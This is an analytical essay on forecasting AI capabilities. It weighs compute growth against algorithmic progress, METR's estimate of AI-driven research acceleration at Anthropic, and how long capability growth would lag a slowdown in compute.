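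The line flattened slightly for the largest models. Allowing for this in the forecast increased the delay for week-long tasks from two years to seven. Two model families are weak evidence for such a large change, but they suggest that the delays could be longer than the simple rule gives.

The test doesn't show whether algorithmic progress depends on compute, because it compares models with the same algorithms. Historical trends can't show this either. Compute and research staff grew steadily while algorithms steadily improved, so the data fit several explanations.

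The answer greatly affects the forecast. The paper estimates that algorithmic efficiency improved about 3.5× a year, with a 95% interval from roughly 1.9× to 37×. With compute growing 4× a year, effective compute would grow 14× a year (4 × 3.5). The table starts from a four-month doubling time and shows the effect of compute growth falling to 2× a year.

| Algorithmic progress after the slowdown | Growth in effective compute per year | Doubling time of time horizons |
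|---|---|---|
| Slows in proportion to compute | 3.7× | 8 months |
| Slows less, because research staff keeps growing | 4.3× | 7.3 months |
| Stays at 3.5× a year | 7× | 5.4 months |
| Speeds up to 12× a year | 24× | 3.3 months |

The second row uses the paper's own check, in which adding human researchers to the model reduces the effect of halving compute growth only from 50% to about 45%. Algorithms would have to improve 7× a year to cancel the slowdown completely.

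Some evidence suggests that algorithmic progress needs growing compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that much of the measured gain may come from a few innovations that help more at larger scale. One example is the transformer, adopted around 2017, whose advantage over the older LSTM design grows as models get larger, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which draws on work by Hans Gundlach and others. Some apparent algorithmic progress would then be a delayed benefit of more compute, and it would shrink if training runs stopped growing.

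Epoch AI also suggests that most software progress may come from better data, which needn't depend on compute in the same way. It warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates of software progress by almost a factor of ten. Epoch AI's older analysis, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, attributed 60–95% of the gains in language models to compute and data, and only 5–40% to new algorithms. However, its data ended in 2023, before reasoning models.

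### Capability has sped up without faster compute growth

If capability growth were strictly proportional to compute growth, capabilities should not have accelerated while compute growth stayed the same. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that on three of four measures, reasoning models brought a one-time jump and growth two to three times as fast. The fourth showed no acceleration.

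Epoch's capability index has also risen faster lately. On Globaia's chart, the best score rose from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025, or about 12 points a year. It then rose about 19 points a year, to 174 in November 2026. Part of the speedup came from a jump in the last month, so the rate could easily fall again.

A one-time gain would change the forecast less than a lasting one. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* considers a case in which time horizons double every 3.5 months for two years and then return to doubling every seven months. They would end up about ten times longer than on the old trend, a gain of roughly two years of ordinary progress. After that, a compute slowdown would affect them as before. The reinforcement-learning catch-up, which can't be repeated, could have produced such a gain.

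The best evidence of a more lasting change comes from inside Anthropic. METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, reviewing internal data on the company's models, compute and research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3× or 3×.

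Much of this relies on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. Globaia reports that the scores of Anthropic's models rose about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speedup. METR's rough guess is that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup by October, mainly by assisting human researchers. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Whitfill, who led the work on the proportionality rule, co-wrote METR's assessment with three others.

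The size of the speedup is much less certain than its existence. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1× to 2.9× depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4× when it includes other laboratories' models. The 1.4× figure may be more accurate if Anthropic was catching up with its rivals in 2025, but it may be too low if those rivals had tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that without the unreleased models, the data could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos followed by growth at the old rate.

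Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but wrote that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

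Suppose benchmark scores rise in line with the logarithm of effective compute, which used to grow 14× a year. If scores now rise 1.3 times as fast as before, effective compute must be growing about 31× a year (14^1.3). If training compute still grows 4× a year, algorithms must be improving almost 8× a year, or 49× if scores rise twice as fast as before. With compute growth of only 2× a year, a 7× improvement in algorithms would be enough to maintain the old 14× growth in effective compute. On these numbers, even the smaller speedup would let training compute slow considerably before capability growth fell below its earlier rate, but only if the faster algorithmic progress continued.

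### Whether AI researchers can replace compute

METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but the proportionality rule uses all R&D compute, including experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI accounts for less than half of the speedup once all R&D compute is counted. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so a company has good reason to buy more compute for experiments. In Anthropic's accounts, spending on training, research and internal use has grown faster than total compute spending, which fits this argument.

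Tadepalli uses a model from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

pace of software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

Labor here includes work done by AI. If compute is fixed, doubling the pace takes 3.5 times as much labor. Doubling both labor and compute also doubles the pace, and in that case labor supplies 55% of the gain. Taking 55% of METR's 80% gives 44%, which is one way to get a figure below half.

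Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express. If so, the same formula implies that software progress would be almost four times as fast (12^0.55) even without more compute. METR's estimate is only about half that, so either the staff overestimate the benefit or something else, possibly experiments, is holding them back.

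The case that AI research can make up for slower compute growth relies on better AI speeding up research, which then produces still better AI. In the extreme case, called a software-only singularity, progress keeps accelerating without any more chips. The model by Whitfill and colleagues assumes this can't happen, so its long delays aren't evidence against such a singularity. METR found no significant bottleneck, including in compute for experiments, that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. But it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the assessment, and Anthropic redacted the analysis.

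The AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, put METR's findings into its own model in November 2026. According to Globaia's summary, the model predicts that 2027 will bring about two years of progress at the old rate if Anthropic's current pace holds, and four to five years if each improvement speeds up the next. METR's data aren't yet sufficient to tell which case is right. Another group, Scheme, noted that one larger training run may account for part of the apparent speedup, and that the true speedup may be only 1.2× to 1.5×.

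The opposing case is that experiments need compute, and a shortage gets worse every year. If R&D compute grows 2× a year instead of 4×, it falls to half its old trend after one year, an eighth after three and a thirty-second after five. In Greenblatt's formula, keeping software progress at the pace it would otherwise have had takes 1.8 times as much labor after one year, 5.5 times as much after three and 17 times as much after five. AI could perhaps supply that much labor, but AIs doing research also need chips, so they compete with experiments for compute. More efficient models would ease this problem by letting the same chips do more research. Innovations that only help at large scale would make it worse, because small experiments could miss them.

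For a year or two, AI assistance could plausibly offset a moderate slowdown in compute. Offsetting a decade-long slowdown requires the much stronger assumption that AI labor keeps growing fast enough to make up for a worsening shortage of experiments. No public evidence tests that assumption, because METR studied a company whose compute was still growing quickly.

### Why capability would slow later than compute

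Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* argues that compute growth will slow once budgets stop rising. A comment on it estimated that capability would lag a compute slowdown by two to three years. Known delays account for much of that lag. A training run finishes about 6 to 15 months after the chips are sold, and the developer then has to test and release the model. Algorithmic progress also adjusts gradually. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, half of that adjustment takes months, and slightly longer once compute growth has slowed.

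The stock of chips adds to the lag because it keeps growing for years after annual spending levels off. Suppose a laboratory's R&D compute grew at the same rate as the chip stock under flat spending, so that its growth fell from 2.5× a year to 1.9×, 1.7× and then 1.6×. A four-month doubling time would then lengthen to about 5.7 months in the first year, 6.9 in the second and 7.7 in the third. The slowdown in capability would therefore build up over several years, even with no other delays.

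The lag could be much shorter if developers chose to use less compute for research. A company that moves chips from research to serving customers reduces its R&D compute at once, even if its total stock of chips is growing. The two-to-three-year estimate therefore fits a slowdown caused by limits on spending or construction better than one caused by a change of strategy or a legal cap.

### Forecasting the two trends together

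A capability forecast should start from the laboratories' total R&D compute instead of the largest training run. OpenAI's flagship runs probably got smaller with GPT-5, but its R&D compute kept growing and its models still improved. The forecaster can then convert compute growth into capability growth under several assumptions about algorithms and add the lag. If R&D compute growth fell from 4× to 2× a year, a reasonable main range for the new capability doubling time would be 5.4 to 8 months, reached over two or three years. AI research might instead speed up algorithmic progress enough to shorten the doubling time. That case should get its own probability, because averaging it into the main range would hide its different consequences.

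These probabilities shouldn't be independent of the compute forecast, because better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2× in 2024, 4.7× in 2025 and at an annualized rate of 8× in the first part of 2026. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance to a compute slowdown by 2029 and a 30% chance to a large AI-driven speedup in research. Multiplying them gives a 15% chance of both, but this is too high if the speedup would bring in enough money to postpone the slowdown. For the same reason, weak progress and falling investment are more likely to occur together than multiplying their probabilities would suggest.

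Comparing laboratories could eventually show how strong the link is between compute growth and time horizons. Compute spending is growing about 4× a year at Anthropic and 3× at OpenAI. If R&D compute grows at the same rates, the proportionality rule implies that OpenAI's time horizons should take five months to double if Anthropic's take four. After two years, Anthropic's would have doubled a little over one more time than OpenAI's. METR would need longer tasks to detect this difference, since its current ones don't give reliable measurements above 16 hours.
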